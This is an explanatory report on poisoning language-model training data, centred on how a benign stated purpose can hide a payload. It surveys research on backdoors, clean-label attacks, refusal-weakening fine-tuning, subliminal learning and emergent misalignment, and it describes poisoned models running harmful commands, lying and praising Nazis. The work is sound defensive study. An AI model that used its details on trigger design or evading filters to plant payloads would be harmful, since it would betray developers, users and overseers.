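# Benign Stated Purposes as Camouflage for Poisoned Training Data

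## How training data is gathered, described and checked

Data poisoning means deliberately altering or adding training data so that the model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. It works because a machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, and the people who build the model rarely write, or even read, all of them. They rely on descriptions instead. A dataset usually comes with a name, some documentation and perhaps a covering message. Together these give the dataset's stated purpose, such as teaching a chatbot to answer billing questions. The stated purpose can be true but incomplete, and it influences what people checking the data think to look for.

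### Where the data comes from

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. A common rule of thumb is to use about twenty tokens per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model), so a model with 13 billion parameters needs about 260 billion tokens. Fine-tuning comes afterwards and uses far less data, typically requests paired with good answers. It turns the text predictor into an assistant or adapts an existing assistant to a specific job. Developers often call everything after pretraining "post-training", which may also include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, making the successful behavior more likely.

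Pretraining text comes mostly from web crawls. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, three open pretraining collections. This is too much text for people to read, so programs sort it.

To measure what the sorting removes, Graf and colleagues replaced readers' comments in saved copies of crawled pages with test text. They then ran the pages through the kind of extraction and filtering that open-model developers use. About 3.4% of pages had a comment section. Extracting a page's plain text kept the comment 71.9% of the time. Rule-based filters for things like length and repetition then passed 28.8% of these pages, a language filter passed 40.4% of those that remained, and a quality filter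 passed 47.1% of what reached it. Multiplied together, these rates put the test text in the final collection on about 0.13% of all crawled pages. By comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Pages with the planted text survived filtering at roughly the same rate as pages with ordinary comments, as expected, since the filters rate the quality of writing and don't test for its intent.

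Fine-tuning data comes from more varied sources. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) counts over 100,000 datasets on Hugging Face, a public repository. Vendors sell data made to order, and customers of fine-tuning services supply their own files. Outside contractors also write much of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that an attacker could in principle infiltrate these contractors, but that researchers have studied this route less than the web. Developers also increasingly collect a large model's answers and train a smaller model to imitate them.

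### One dataset, from upload to training

Suppose a small firm wants a model that answers customers in a particular style. An employee searches a repository, picks out a dataset by its name, reads its stated purpose on the documentation page, looks over a few sample rows and decides whether the data is worth having. Companies publish little about who does this review or how much of a dataset the reviewers look at.

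OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers of its fine-tuning service, lists four steps: build the dataset, upload it, start a training job, and evaluate the result. The dataset file has one example per line and must contain at least ten examples, though OpenAI suggests starting with fifty. The upload request includes a "purpose" field, but it only marks the file as being for fine-tuning. None of the four steps requires documentation of the dataset, or requires anyone at OpenAI to read a description of what the examples should teach.

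A program screens the fine-tuning file. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer reported that the company's public moderation tool passed nearly every row of a file, but the fine-tuning service then rejected the whole file as unsafe. The customer wondered whether the service adds up risk across rows. One complaint is weak evidence about how the screening works, but it suggests that a file can fail as a whole even when its rows pass individually.

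Training then takes minutes or hours, after which a person tests the new model and decides whether to use it. OpenAI advises customers to set aside part of the same dataset for this test. This is a sensible way to check whether the model has learned the intended job, but it does poorly at detecting other behaviour because the held-out examples share the stated purpose of the rest. If a few poisoned rows land in the test set, a model that reproduces them scores well.

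OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. On May 7, 2026, it barred organisations new to fine-tuning from starting jobs, and active customers can start them only until January 6, 2027, according to a company email quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Firms that fine-tune downloadable models on their own machines follow much the same steps as OpenAI's customers, but they have no upload screen unless they build one.

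### Backdoors, and how to score a check

The simplest example of poisoning is *BadNets* (2017), in which Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg digitally placed stickers on stop signs in the training pictures for image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. A classifier trained this way handles ordinary signs correctly but makes specific mistakes when a sign has the sticker. Fendley and colleagues describe this work as the first demonstration of poisoning in deep neural networks.

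The sticker is a trigger, the cue that sets off the unwanted behaviour. A behaviour that appears only when its trigger is present is a backdoor. The payload is the unwanted behaviour itself, which here is the misreading of the sign and in a software package would be the malicious code. In the basic recipe the attacker also changes the label on each altered picture, so a careful reader could notice that the label is wrong. In clean-label poisoning, every example carries the label a competent person would give it, so there are no wrong labels to notice.

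Ordinary testing does little to reveal a backdoor. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested backdoors in several simple classifiers, using two standard sets of small images, handwritten digits and clothing. The backdoor worked on at least 96.7% of triggered images in every condition. Accuracy on normal digits changed by no more than 1.15 percentage points. The largest drop on normal clothing images was 3.3 points, in a run with a fifth of the data poisoned.

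A check for poisoned data can be judged by its detection rate, the share of poisoned items it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless items it flags. When poison is rare, the false-alarm rate matters at least as much as the detection rate. In a dataset of a million rows, 250 of them poisoned, a filter with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 248 poisoned rows and roughly 10,000 harmless ones. Someone would then have to review the flagged rows, about one in forty of which is poisoned, and the filter would still have missed two or three poisoned rows.

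### How little poisoned data has sufficed

The figure of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They pretrained 72 models from scratch, at four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish when it encountered a trigger. The team measured the effect using perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly broken text. With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough to implant the backdoor. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

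Fine-tuning can be poisoned with even fewer examples, at least when the payload is mild. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 harmless ones and fine-tuned twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. The payload was a mention of a chosen item, such as a country or a year, whenever the model did a particular kind of task. The task itself serves as the cue, so the attack needs no separate trigger of the kind used in BadNets. Eleven of the twelve models produced the mention more than 70% of the time in their most vulnerable configuration. On average, it appeared in under 0.5% of answers to unrelated tasks.

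Ten examples can be enough in the most vulnerable configuration, but they often fail in others. The success rate averaged over all sixteen configurations was 38.8%. These figures are for writing a poem from a title, and the averages on the two other tasks were 22.0% and 12.3%. The training method mattered even more. Most runs adjusted only a small set of added parameters, a popular way to save money. When Sun and colleagues compared this with updating the whole model, mean success was 43.1% for the cheaper method and 4.7% for the full update.

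*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the third result, which drew news coverage in November 2026. The researchers, mainly at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic, poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining collection, then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor's payload was a harmful command. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the backdoor survived all the clean training, and the main reported success rate was 92.7%.

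The researchers drew 32 separate responses to each test request and counted a success if any one of them contained the harmful command. They reasoned that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This is a fair measure of eventual exposure, but not of the chance that a given run goes wrong. The command appeared in 50.9% of individual responses, ranging from 37.2% to 61.8% across three repeats of the training. The backdoor also worked unevenly across requests. If every request had the same roughly even odds, 32 tries would almost never all fail, yet about 7% of requests produced no harmful command. With a second, rarer trigger, the any-of-32 rate was 10.5% and the single-response rate was 1.8%.

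### Number or share?

Souly and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned documents decides the outcome and their share of the data hardly matters. Their fine-tuning experiments support this: with the number of poisoned examples held fixed, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the backdoor. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, also found across 161 fine-tuning runs that number mattered and share did not, although their backdoor needed at least three times 250 poisoned examples. PoisonForge cannot show whether number or share matters, because nearly all of its runs used the same ten poisoned examples in a thousand.

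The results of Hu and colleagues are hard to reconcile with any fixed number of documents. They tried 250 documents in five runs, and the success rate was zero in every run. Their main result used 0.1% of the data, or roughly half a million documents. Results between those amounts were inconsistent. With 50,000 documents and the rarer trigger, the any-of-32 rate was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. The number of documents was constant across those runs while their share of the data fell steadily from 0.07% to 0.01%, so neither quantity alone predicts the pattern. Model size also varied, and each figure comes from a single training run, so much of this may be noise.

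The gap with Souly and colleagues is most likely due to the payload. Their backdoor produced gibberish, which is easy to learn, and they measured it during pretraining, before any post-training could weaken it. An exact command that must survive several rounds of clean training is harder to plant. Souly and colleagues had listed both survival through post-training and the data needs of more complex behaviours as open questions. Their figure of 250 is best read as what one simple backdoor required, and it is a poor basis for a safety threshold in either direction.

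*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that lowering the share of poisoned examples, by adding similar clean ones to a fixed poisoned set, could strengthen a backdoor. The effect peaked at intermediate shares.

The studies also disagree about model size. Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor grew stronger as model size increased from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues planted a mild preference for one company over another and found that larger models kept less of it after fine-tuning. Their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one about ten times the size kept under 15%. Sun and colleagues found no consistent relationship. These results may not conflict, because the payloads again differ so much.

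Whether the harm from poisoning depends on the number of poisoned rows or their share of the dataset matters to someone who checks the data by reading a sample. If 250 rows in a set of 100,000 are poisoned, a reader who picks 1,000 rows at random has about a 92% chance of drawing at least one of them. With the same 250 in a set of a million, the chance drops to about 22%. If the harm depends on number, the larger set is just as dangerous to the model and much harder to check by sampling. These odds cover only whether a poisoned row appears in the sample, not whether the reader sees anything wrong with it.

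## What it means for a stated purpose to hide a payload

A dataset that carries a payload can also teach a harmless task, called the cover task, which makes its stated purpose true but incomplete. For example, a file of customer-service chats labelled "billing support" might teach a model to answer billing questions (the cover task) and to recommend one company's products whenever someone asks for advice (the payload).

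A stated purpose hides a payload when reviewers approve the data because it fits its description, but would have questioned the same rows if they had come with a different description or none. Plenty of bad data gets through because nobody looked at it, and in those cases the description didn't hide the payload.

A dataset whose stated purpose hides a payload resembles what software security calls a *Trojan horse*. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes this as a program that seems useful but also has a hidden and possibly malicious function. XZ Utils, a working compression tool that carried a backdoor in 2024, is a well-known example. An investigator can eventually find the lines of code responsible for a Trojan horse's hidden function. A dataset's payload can be harder to locate because it is a behavior the model learns from many rows, and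 it may not appear in any single one.

### False, incomplete and innocent descriptions

Some descriptions of training data are false. A dataset described as maths problems might contain few of them, or a picture of a cat might be captioned "dog". In principle, anyone can catch this by comparing the description with the contents.

Other stated purposes are true but incomplete. In *Do as I do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) altered the form of the rows in seven standard datasets, whose questions have definite right answers, so that training on them would weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. They tested one of these, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. After training on one altered version, the model answered 83.9% of the questions correctly, about the same as the 83.6% before, but its compliance with harmful requests rose from zero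 to 56%. Training on the unaltered data raised accuracy to 86.9% and compliance to only 0.2%. A customer who tested only the advertised task would have concluded that the altered dataset did little to improve accuracy. Two other altered versions cut accuracy to 76% and 62%, which the customer would probably have noticed.

A description can also be innocent, meaning that it is true and the provider knows of no harm in the data. An incomplete description differs from an innocent one in what the provider knows, and the file may not show that. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, warned that an attacker who knew harmless data could weaken refusals might search for the harmless datasets that weaken them most. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that training on specially filtered harmless recordings raised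 the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87%. A well-meaning firm could in principle choose the same data by accident.

Official definitions of data poisoning depend on who supplied the data. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines it as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data, so the same file counts as poisoned from one provider and clean from another. This is a sensible way to define an attack, but it gives little help to a reviewer who has only the file. NIST also cites a theoretical result that a defender cannot distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature of the data without some assumption about the attack.

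### Other ways to hide a payload

Some triggers are very hard to see. NIST describes image backdoors whose trigger is concealed in the image data or looks like a natural reflection. These triggers escape even someone inspecting the image closely, whatever the dataset's documentation says. An attacker can combine an invisible trigger with a reassuring stated purpose, but can also use either one alone. The PoisonForge attack, for instance, had no inserted trigger.

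Burying a few bad rows among many hides them in a different way, by making it unlikely that anyone reads them. Fendley and colleagues found that researchers use "stealthiness" both for poison that is hard to recognise and for poisoning only a small fraction of the data. One way to tell the two apart is to show a reviewer a poisoned row. If the reviewer sees the problem at once, rarity was hiding it, and reading more rows would help. If the reviewer studies the row and decides it belongs in the dataset, reading more rows like it probably won't help.

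Clean-label poisoning is a closer comparison, because a careful reader of the poisoned row also finds nothing wrong with it. But a clean label only means that the row's answer is correct, not that the row fits the purpose claimed for the whole dataset. For example, a correct answer to a chemistry question has a clean label but still looks out of place in a billing dataset.

When data is openly dual-use, its stated purpose doesn't hide the potential for harm. A collection of malicious programs for training virus detectors could also help someone write viruses, but everyone involved knows this, so a reviewer can weigh the risk against the benefits.

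### Safety datasets

Data that teaches models to behave safely often contains a lot of harmful text. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) explains that developers commonly fine-tune a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. A reviewer who deleted every row containing a harmful request would therefore delete the refusals the model is meant to learn. The stated purpose of safety training is a good reason to keep these requests, and they are not a payload if the responses really are refusals.

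The same excuse could cover rows with very different answers. Qi and colleagues took 100 harmful requests, paired with harmful answers, from a published red-teaming dataset, which records people attacking a model to find its weaknesses. After training on these examples, GPT-3.5 gave answers with the worst harmfulness rating to 91.8% of test requests, up from 1.8%. Qi and colleagues did not disguise the data as safety training, but a reviewer who accepted "this is safety data" as a reason for the harmful requests, and didn't read the answers, could pass rows like these. That would be a clear case of a purpose hiding a payload, because the same rows would alarm anyone who saw them in a billing dataset.

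Honest safety data can also have unwanted side effects that nobody hid in it. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* traces one of them, the refusal of harmless requests, to cues in the training examples. The model learns to refuse requests containing wording that appeared in harmful ones, and some of that wording is ordinary.

### Nightshade

Nightshade (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) is a free tool that lets artists alter their pictures so that image generators trained on them learn false associations, such as drawing a cow when asked for a car. The alterations are designed so that people see no difference. The tool needs few pictures because any single subject is rare even in a large collection. Shan, Ding and colleagues found that in a set of 600 million captioned images, more than 92% of the nouns they checked each appeared with under 0.04% of the images. Fewer than 100 altered pictures could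 change what Stable Diffusion SDXL, a leading image generator at the time, drew for a chosen word.

Shan and colleagues also tried a cruder attack that paired pictures with the wrong captions, which needed 500 to 1,000 pictures. A program that checks whether a caption matches its picture caught 89% of these mismatched pictures and 47% of the Nightshade pictures. In both tests it also flagged 10% of clean pictures.

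Nightshade's makers have been open about their aim. They present it as a deterrent to companies that ignore requests not to scrape artists' work, and they told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about it before publication. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in the first five days. Others have since taken up the idea. Foley (2026), in *This free font "poisons" AI*, describes ShieldFont, a typeface meant to pollute unauthorised AI training.

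The University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* recommends against marking individual pictures as "Nightshaded", because companies would then filter them out and the poison would fail. But in their paper, Shan and colleagues count filtering as a kind of success, since a company doesn't train on the pictures it throws out.

Nightshade is data poisoning, but it relies little on a stated purpose to hide the poison. An altered picture looks ordinary even without its caption. The artist also never offers it as training data. The artist posts it for people to look at, and the company that scrapes it decides to train on it.

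### Harmless data that weakens refusals

In 2023 Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chatbots on Alpaca and Dolly, popular collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They sent each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the responses. After training on Alpaca, the share of responses with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. The increases after Dolly were somewhat smaller. The researchers suggested that the model may forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse.

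The type of data mattered a great deal. Eiras and colleagues found no such damage when they trained Llama-2 on their seven question-and-answer datasets in the usual, unaltered form. The trained model still complied with none of the harmful requests in one set, and with fewer in a second set than the original model had.

A much larger experiment from November 2026 mostly supports this split. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data to make 138 versions. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of them. In the main experiment, which covered seven of the models, open-ended instruction data caused a rise that large in 54 of 63 runs. Maths problems and medical exam questions rarely did, though maths problems raised one model's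 compliance by 23 to 35 points. Repeating a run with a different random seed changed compliance by up to 26 points, so a provider who tested one run and found no harm could easily have been lucky.

Updating the whole model did more damage than training only a small set of added parameters. PoisonForge found the reverse for deliberate poisoning. The two effects may have little in common except that both come from fine-tuning.

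Cao and colleagues also looked at why the models refused less. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones using the original model's internal activity, then applied it unchanged to the 138 fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probe separated the two groups about as well as before in every version. At the last step before the answer, it kept a median of only 38% of its original separation in models whose refusals had weakened, against 87% in the others. The models still registered that a request was harmful, so forgetting seems a poor explanation. The probe can't show whether the change at that last step caused the weaker refusals or just accompanied them.

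None of this is an example of a stated purpose hiding a payload. Alpaca would pass review under almost any description, or none, because its rows contain nothing objectionable. Hiding the stated purpose from reviewers would therefore not help them catch this kind of harm.

### The argument

The case for distrusting approval based on a stated purpose has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Reviewers use the stated purpose to decide what would look wrong.
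2. Harmful data can look right for its purpose.
3. Training responds to patterns in the data, whatever the description says.
4. So approval of data as fit for its purpose is weak evidence that the data is safe.

Reviewers can hardly avoid relying on the stated purpose to some extent. A request for help with robbing a bank is out of place among maths problems but normal in a safety dataset, and reviewers need the purpose to know which to expect. It takes experiments to find out how much they miss as a result. A reassuring description can't affect a program that reads only the rows, as many content filters do, so the premise applies only to people and to AI reviewers that receive the description along with the data.

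There is decent evidence that harmful data can look harmless. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged at most 0.61% of the rows in any of the altered datasets that Eiras and colleagues made. When Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge their training data, it gave all 100 openly harmful examples the worst rating but flagged none of ten subtler ones, which weakened GPT-3.5's refusals nearly as much. Data that passes these filters may still look wrong for its stated purpose, because the filters search for harmful content and don't check whether a row belongs in a set of quiz questions. Eiras and colleagues acknowledge that an analysis of how their altered rows are built would have a good chance of detecting them, and a person who knew what the original questions looked like might find the altered ones odd.

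That training ignores the description follows from how it works. Qi and colleagues write fine-tuning as a search for the change Δθ to the model's parameters θ that makes this sum as small as possible:

−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here uᵢ is the user's message in example i, aᵢ is the answer the model should learn to give, and sᵢ is the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the message. The sum gets smaller as the model assigns higher probability to the example answers. It doesn't include the dataset's name or documentation, so rewriting them would not change the trained model. It also doesn't limit what the model learns to the intended task. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model trained on a narrow task such as writing insecure code starts to misbehave much more widely. The main exception is a purpose written into the rows themselves, perhaps in the system prompt,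 because that text is part of the data and can affect what the model learns.

Approval is weaker evidence that a dataset is clean when reviewers would also approve many poisoned ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one dataset in 100 carries a payload and that reviewers approve 95% of the clean ones. If they also approve 85% of the poisoned ones, about 0.9% of approved datasets carry a payload, so the review has barely reduced the original 1% rate. If they approve only 10% of the poisoned ones, the rate drops to about 0.1%. Most approved datasets are safe in both cases because most datasets were safe before review.

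The best reply to this argument is that a stated purpose gives reviewers a claim to check. If the provider says that a file is a well-known set of maths problems, the reviewer can compare it with the published original and ask about every difference. An honest purpose is also informative in itself, because question-and-answer data weakened refusals much less often than open-ended instructions did. This reply is convincing when the description is false. It is less convincing when the description is true but incomplete, because every claim will check out and the reviewer will still have to think to look for something that nobody mentioned.

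## Data that fits its stated purpose and still teaches something else

Image researchers showed in 2018 that harmful training data can look right for its purpose, including the label on every picture. Language model researchers have since found clear cases in which no single row contains the payload.

### Pictures with correct labels

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) introduced the term "clean-label" in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. They wanted a classifier to get one particular picture wrong, such as a certain photo of a fish, and to behave normally otherwise. To make the poison, they slightly altered a picture of a dog so that the network's internal representation of it was close to that of the fish. The altered picture still looked like a dog, so a person would correctly label it "dog". Training on it tended to make the network classify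 the fish as a dog.

In the main test, the team retrained only the last layer of an existing network, a common way to save effort, on 1,800 clean pictures and one poisoned one. They ran this 1,099 times with a different target picture each time, and the attack always succeeded. The classifier's accuracy started at 99.5% and never fell by more than 0.4 points, so an ordinary accuracy test would have given almost no sign of the attack. The perfect success rate depended heavily on the set-up. The layer had more adjustable weights than there were training pictures, so it was bound to memorise all of them, including the poisoned one. The attacker also had to know the network in advance. When the team retrained every layer of a different network, they used about 50 poisoned pictures and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

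Backdoor attacks took longer to adapt because the standard method depends on wrong labels, such as "bird" on a picture of a truck. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, tested how easily such labels expose the attack. They put 100 poisoned pictures in a training set of 50,000, trained a simple classifier on 1,024 pictures known to be clean, and used it to rank the whole set by how badly each label fitted its picture. The 300 worst-ranked pictures included about 20 of the poisoned ones, while a random 300 would include less than one on average. The check missed about 80 of the poisoned pictures, but a handful of trucks and ships labelled "bird", all with the same mark in the corner, would probably make most reviewers suspicious.

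An attacker can avoid wrong labels by putting the trigger only on pictures that already belong to the chosen category, such as real birds labelled "bird". Turner and colleagues tried this, and it mostly failed. Even when a quarter of a category's pictures carried the trigger, the backdoor worked more than half the time for only one of the ten categories. A clear picture of a bird is enough to predict "bird", so the trigger adds little that would help the model during training. Wrong labels expose the poisoned pictures, but they also make the backdoor work because the trigger is the only thing in the picture that predicts the label.

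Turner and colleagues then showed that correctly labelled pictures can plant a backdoor if they are hard for a model to recognise but still plausible to a person. With 75 such pictures, the backdoor worked more than half the time for half of the categories, and accuracy on ordinary pictures did not appear to change. Stronger alterations worked better but made the labels less believable, so the researchers limited the alterations to a level where every picture they inspected still matched its label.

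They conclude that human inspection "might be inherently ineffective". Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they judged the pictures themselves instead of testing independent reviewers. The altered pictures may still stand out to a filter like the one above, because they are designed to be hard to classify. But a person who opens a flagged picture now finds a bird labelled "bird", and has to decide whether its odd appearance is worth investigating.

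### Counting wrong labels

Most research treats "clean-label" as a yes-or-no property. Fendley and colleagues, who found 15 papers on clean labels among the 65 poisoning papers they reviewed, propose a measure called human label disagreement. It compares each poisoned row's label with the one a person would give. Their printed formula adds one for every match, so despite its name it counts agreement, and it gives a total instead of a share. Reversing it and dividing by the number of poisoned rows, n, gives a more usable version:

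disagreement = (1/n) Σ 1[ℓᵢ ≠ hᵢ]

Here ℓᵢ is row i's label in the dataset, hᵢ is the label a person would choose, and 1[…] equals one when the two labels differ and zero when they match.

Suppose an attacker alters 20 film reviews in a dataset that labels reviews positive or negative. Someone reads the 20 reviews without seeing the labels and judges each one, matching the dataset's label on 17 and differing on 3. The disagreement rate is 3/20, or 15%, but the formula as printed would give 17. For a perfectly clean-label attack, the disagreement rate would be zero because the reader's judgments would match every label.

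Collecting human labels takes work, so researchers who build clean-label attacks usually limit how visible their changes are and assume that the correct label stays the same. This assumption is reasonable for tiny changes to a picture but much weaker for text, where adding the word "no" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

A bigger gap in the measure is that it misses labels that are individually correct but misleading as a group. If every review that mentions a certain actor is positive and correctly labelled, the disagreement is zero, but a model may still learn to associate the actor's name with praise. Fendley and colleagues describe a similar experiment in which researchers used correctly labelled text to tie names such as James Bond and Joe Biden to positive sentiment. The measure also assumes that each row has one right label. This is reasonable for sorting reviews but much less so for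 a chatbot's answers, since two people asked to write a poem would write different ones.

### A preference carried by lists of numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed one copy of a language model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, such as owls. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers, and a program threw out any reply that contained anything but numbers. A second copy of the same model, the student, trained on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction. When the researchers asked the student for its favourite animal, it answered "owl" more often than it had before training.

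Later teams have reproduced and measured the effect. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained students on 100,000 lists from a teacher that loved cats. When asked what animal they loved, the students named a cat in 42% of answers, compared with 8% for the original model. Some traits transferred much less well. Students of an owl-loving teacher named an owl in only 9% of answers. The students' internal representations of unrelated photographs also shifted towards their teacher's favourite animal or colour, and the average shift was nearly seven times larger with 100,000 lists than with 10,000.

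The word "preference" may overstate what the student learns. Amjith and colleagues also trained students on numbers from a teacher that hated cats, and these students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, almost as often as students whose teacher loved cats. The students seem to have picked up the topic of cats but not much of the teacher's attitude. The result was different for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers when their teacher loved it and 3% when their teacher hated it.

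Favourite animals are easy to measure, but the same method can also transmit harmful traits. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to behave maliciously and trained student models on its number lists. The students gave misaligned answers to 29.55% of test questions. Other researchers have found the effect with computer code and written-out reasoning in place of numbers.

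A dataset like this would fit the stated purpose "practice at continuing number lists", but the description would hide very little because the rows would look just as harmless without it. Subliminal learning is strong evidence that harmful data can look right for its stated purpose, but it doesn't show whether a stated purpose misleads reviewers.

The effect also depends on which model is trained on the data. Cloud and colleagues found that a student didn't acquire the trait when its base model differed from the teacher's. Liu and colleagues found much weaker transfer between different models, though they cite other research in which traits passed between model families through filtered records of AI agents at work. The same file could therefore change one customer's model but not another's. Someone who inspects only the file can't tell which will happen, and knowing which model wrote the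 data would help more than rereading the rows.

### Why the numbers work

Several explanations appeared in 2026, and they partly fit together. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, concentrate on what the student learns. As a language model processes text, it produces internal values called activations. Adding a fixed set of values to them, called a steering vector, can push the model towards a topic or mood. The researchers measured how the teacher's instruction shifted its activations:

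v = average over requests x of [h(trait instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x)]

Here h stands for the model's activations, so v is the average shift that the instruction causes in them. Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in a direction closely aligned with v. Adding the student's shift to an untouched model reproduced much of the trait, and cancelling it in the student removed more than half of the trait. When the researchers removed v from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student. They also tested 16 animals, and the student failed to learn the ones for which the steering vector had no effect.

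They explain the role of the base model by proposing that a steering vector has two kinds of effect. Some relate to its meaning, such as talking about cats, and a filter can remove those. Others are accidental and specific to the model, such as a slight bias towards certain numbers. The accidental effects survive the filter, and a copy of the same model can match them most easily by adopting the whole vector, including the tendency to talk about cats.

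Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested this idea of accidental links by adding random noise to the weights of the model that served as both teacher and student. If the numbers carried a faint but meaningful association, such as nines for a cat's nine lives, the noise should have obscured it. Instead, the effect became 1.9 times stronger in one model and 1.3 times stronger in another. This suggests that the numbers contain no hidden meaning for a reviewer to find.

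Liu and colleagues explain how such a weak signal can add up. For each number list r that the teacher wrote in reply to a request p, they calculated how much more probable the list was under the biased instruction than under neutral ones:

G(p, r) = log P(r | biased, p) − average of log P(r | neutral, p)

G can be positive or negative for a single list, but its average over everything the teacher writes is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. This divergence is never negative, so the lists lean toward the teacher on average, even though many individual lists lean the other way.

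The training results fit this account. A single list's G barely predicted how training on that list would move the student, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. Liu and colleagues then sorted lists into ten groups by G and trained a separate student on each group. The group's average G was a much better predictor of how far the student moved over 200 training steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.85. Averaging removes noise whatever the mechanism, so the two sets of correlations aren't directly comparable. In a more direct test, they penalised movement in the measured direction during training, which cut the rate of misaligned answers from 29.55% to 6.45%.

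Researchers also disagree about whether students imitate a steering vector when the teacher's bias comes from an instruction. Hadley and Gultepe found that students did so only if a steering vector had been used to create the bias. Blank and colleagues found that students of instructed teachers imitated one too. This may be partly because they looked for different vectors. Blank and colleagues calculated theirs from the instruction to love the animal, while Hadley and Gultepe used requests for information about it. That wouldn't explain why Hadley and Gultepe also failed when they tried to learn a steering vector directly from an instructed teacher's numbers.

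Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect is robust. LoRA is a popular fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters. They found that subliminal learning first grew and then shrank as they increased the number of added parameters, and disappeared when they trained the whole model. The effect also depended on whether the test included the model's default instructions. In their best run with those instructions, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers to questions about its preferences, but in about 13% when the test left them out. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

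Blank and colleagues also saw no subliminal learning with full updates in three models, so this limit looks fairly solid. It offers a reviewer limited reassurance, though, because many firms use the cheaper method, and PoisonForge found that ordinary poisoning also works much better with that method. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in models trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models. Results for the same model can also conflict. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe raised that model's preference for the chosen animal to nearly 100%.

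The teacher may not be necessary. Long and Paulo (2026) report in a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, that they shifted a model's favourite animal by choosing which of a set of truly random numbers it learned from.

### Insecure code, with and without a reason

Unlike the rows in subliminal learning, the rows that cause emergent misalignment have a visible fault, but its effects spread surprisingly far. Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on programming requests paired with insecure code. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the trained model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

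This data fits the description "answers to programming requests", and a reviewer who only checked that the code worked might pass it. A security specialist would object, probably because the model would learn to write bad code, but nothing in the rows suggests that it would learn to praise Nazis.

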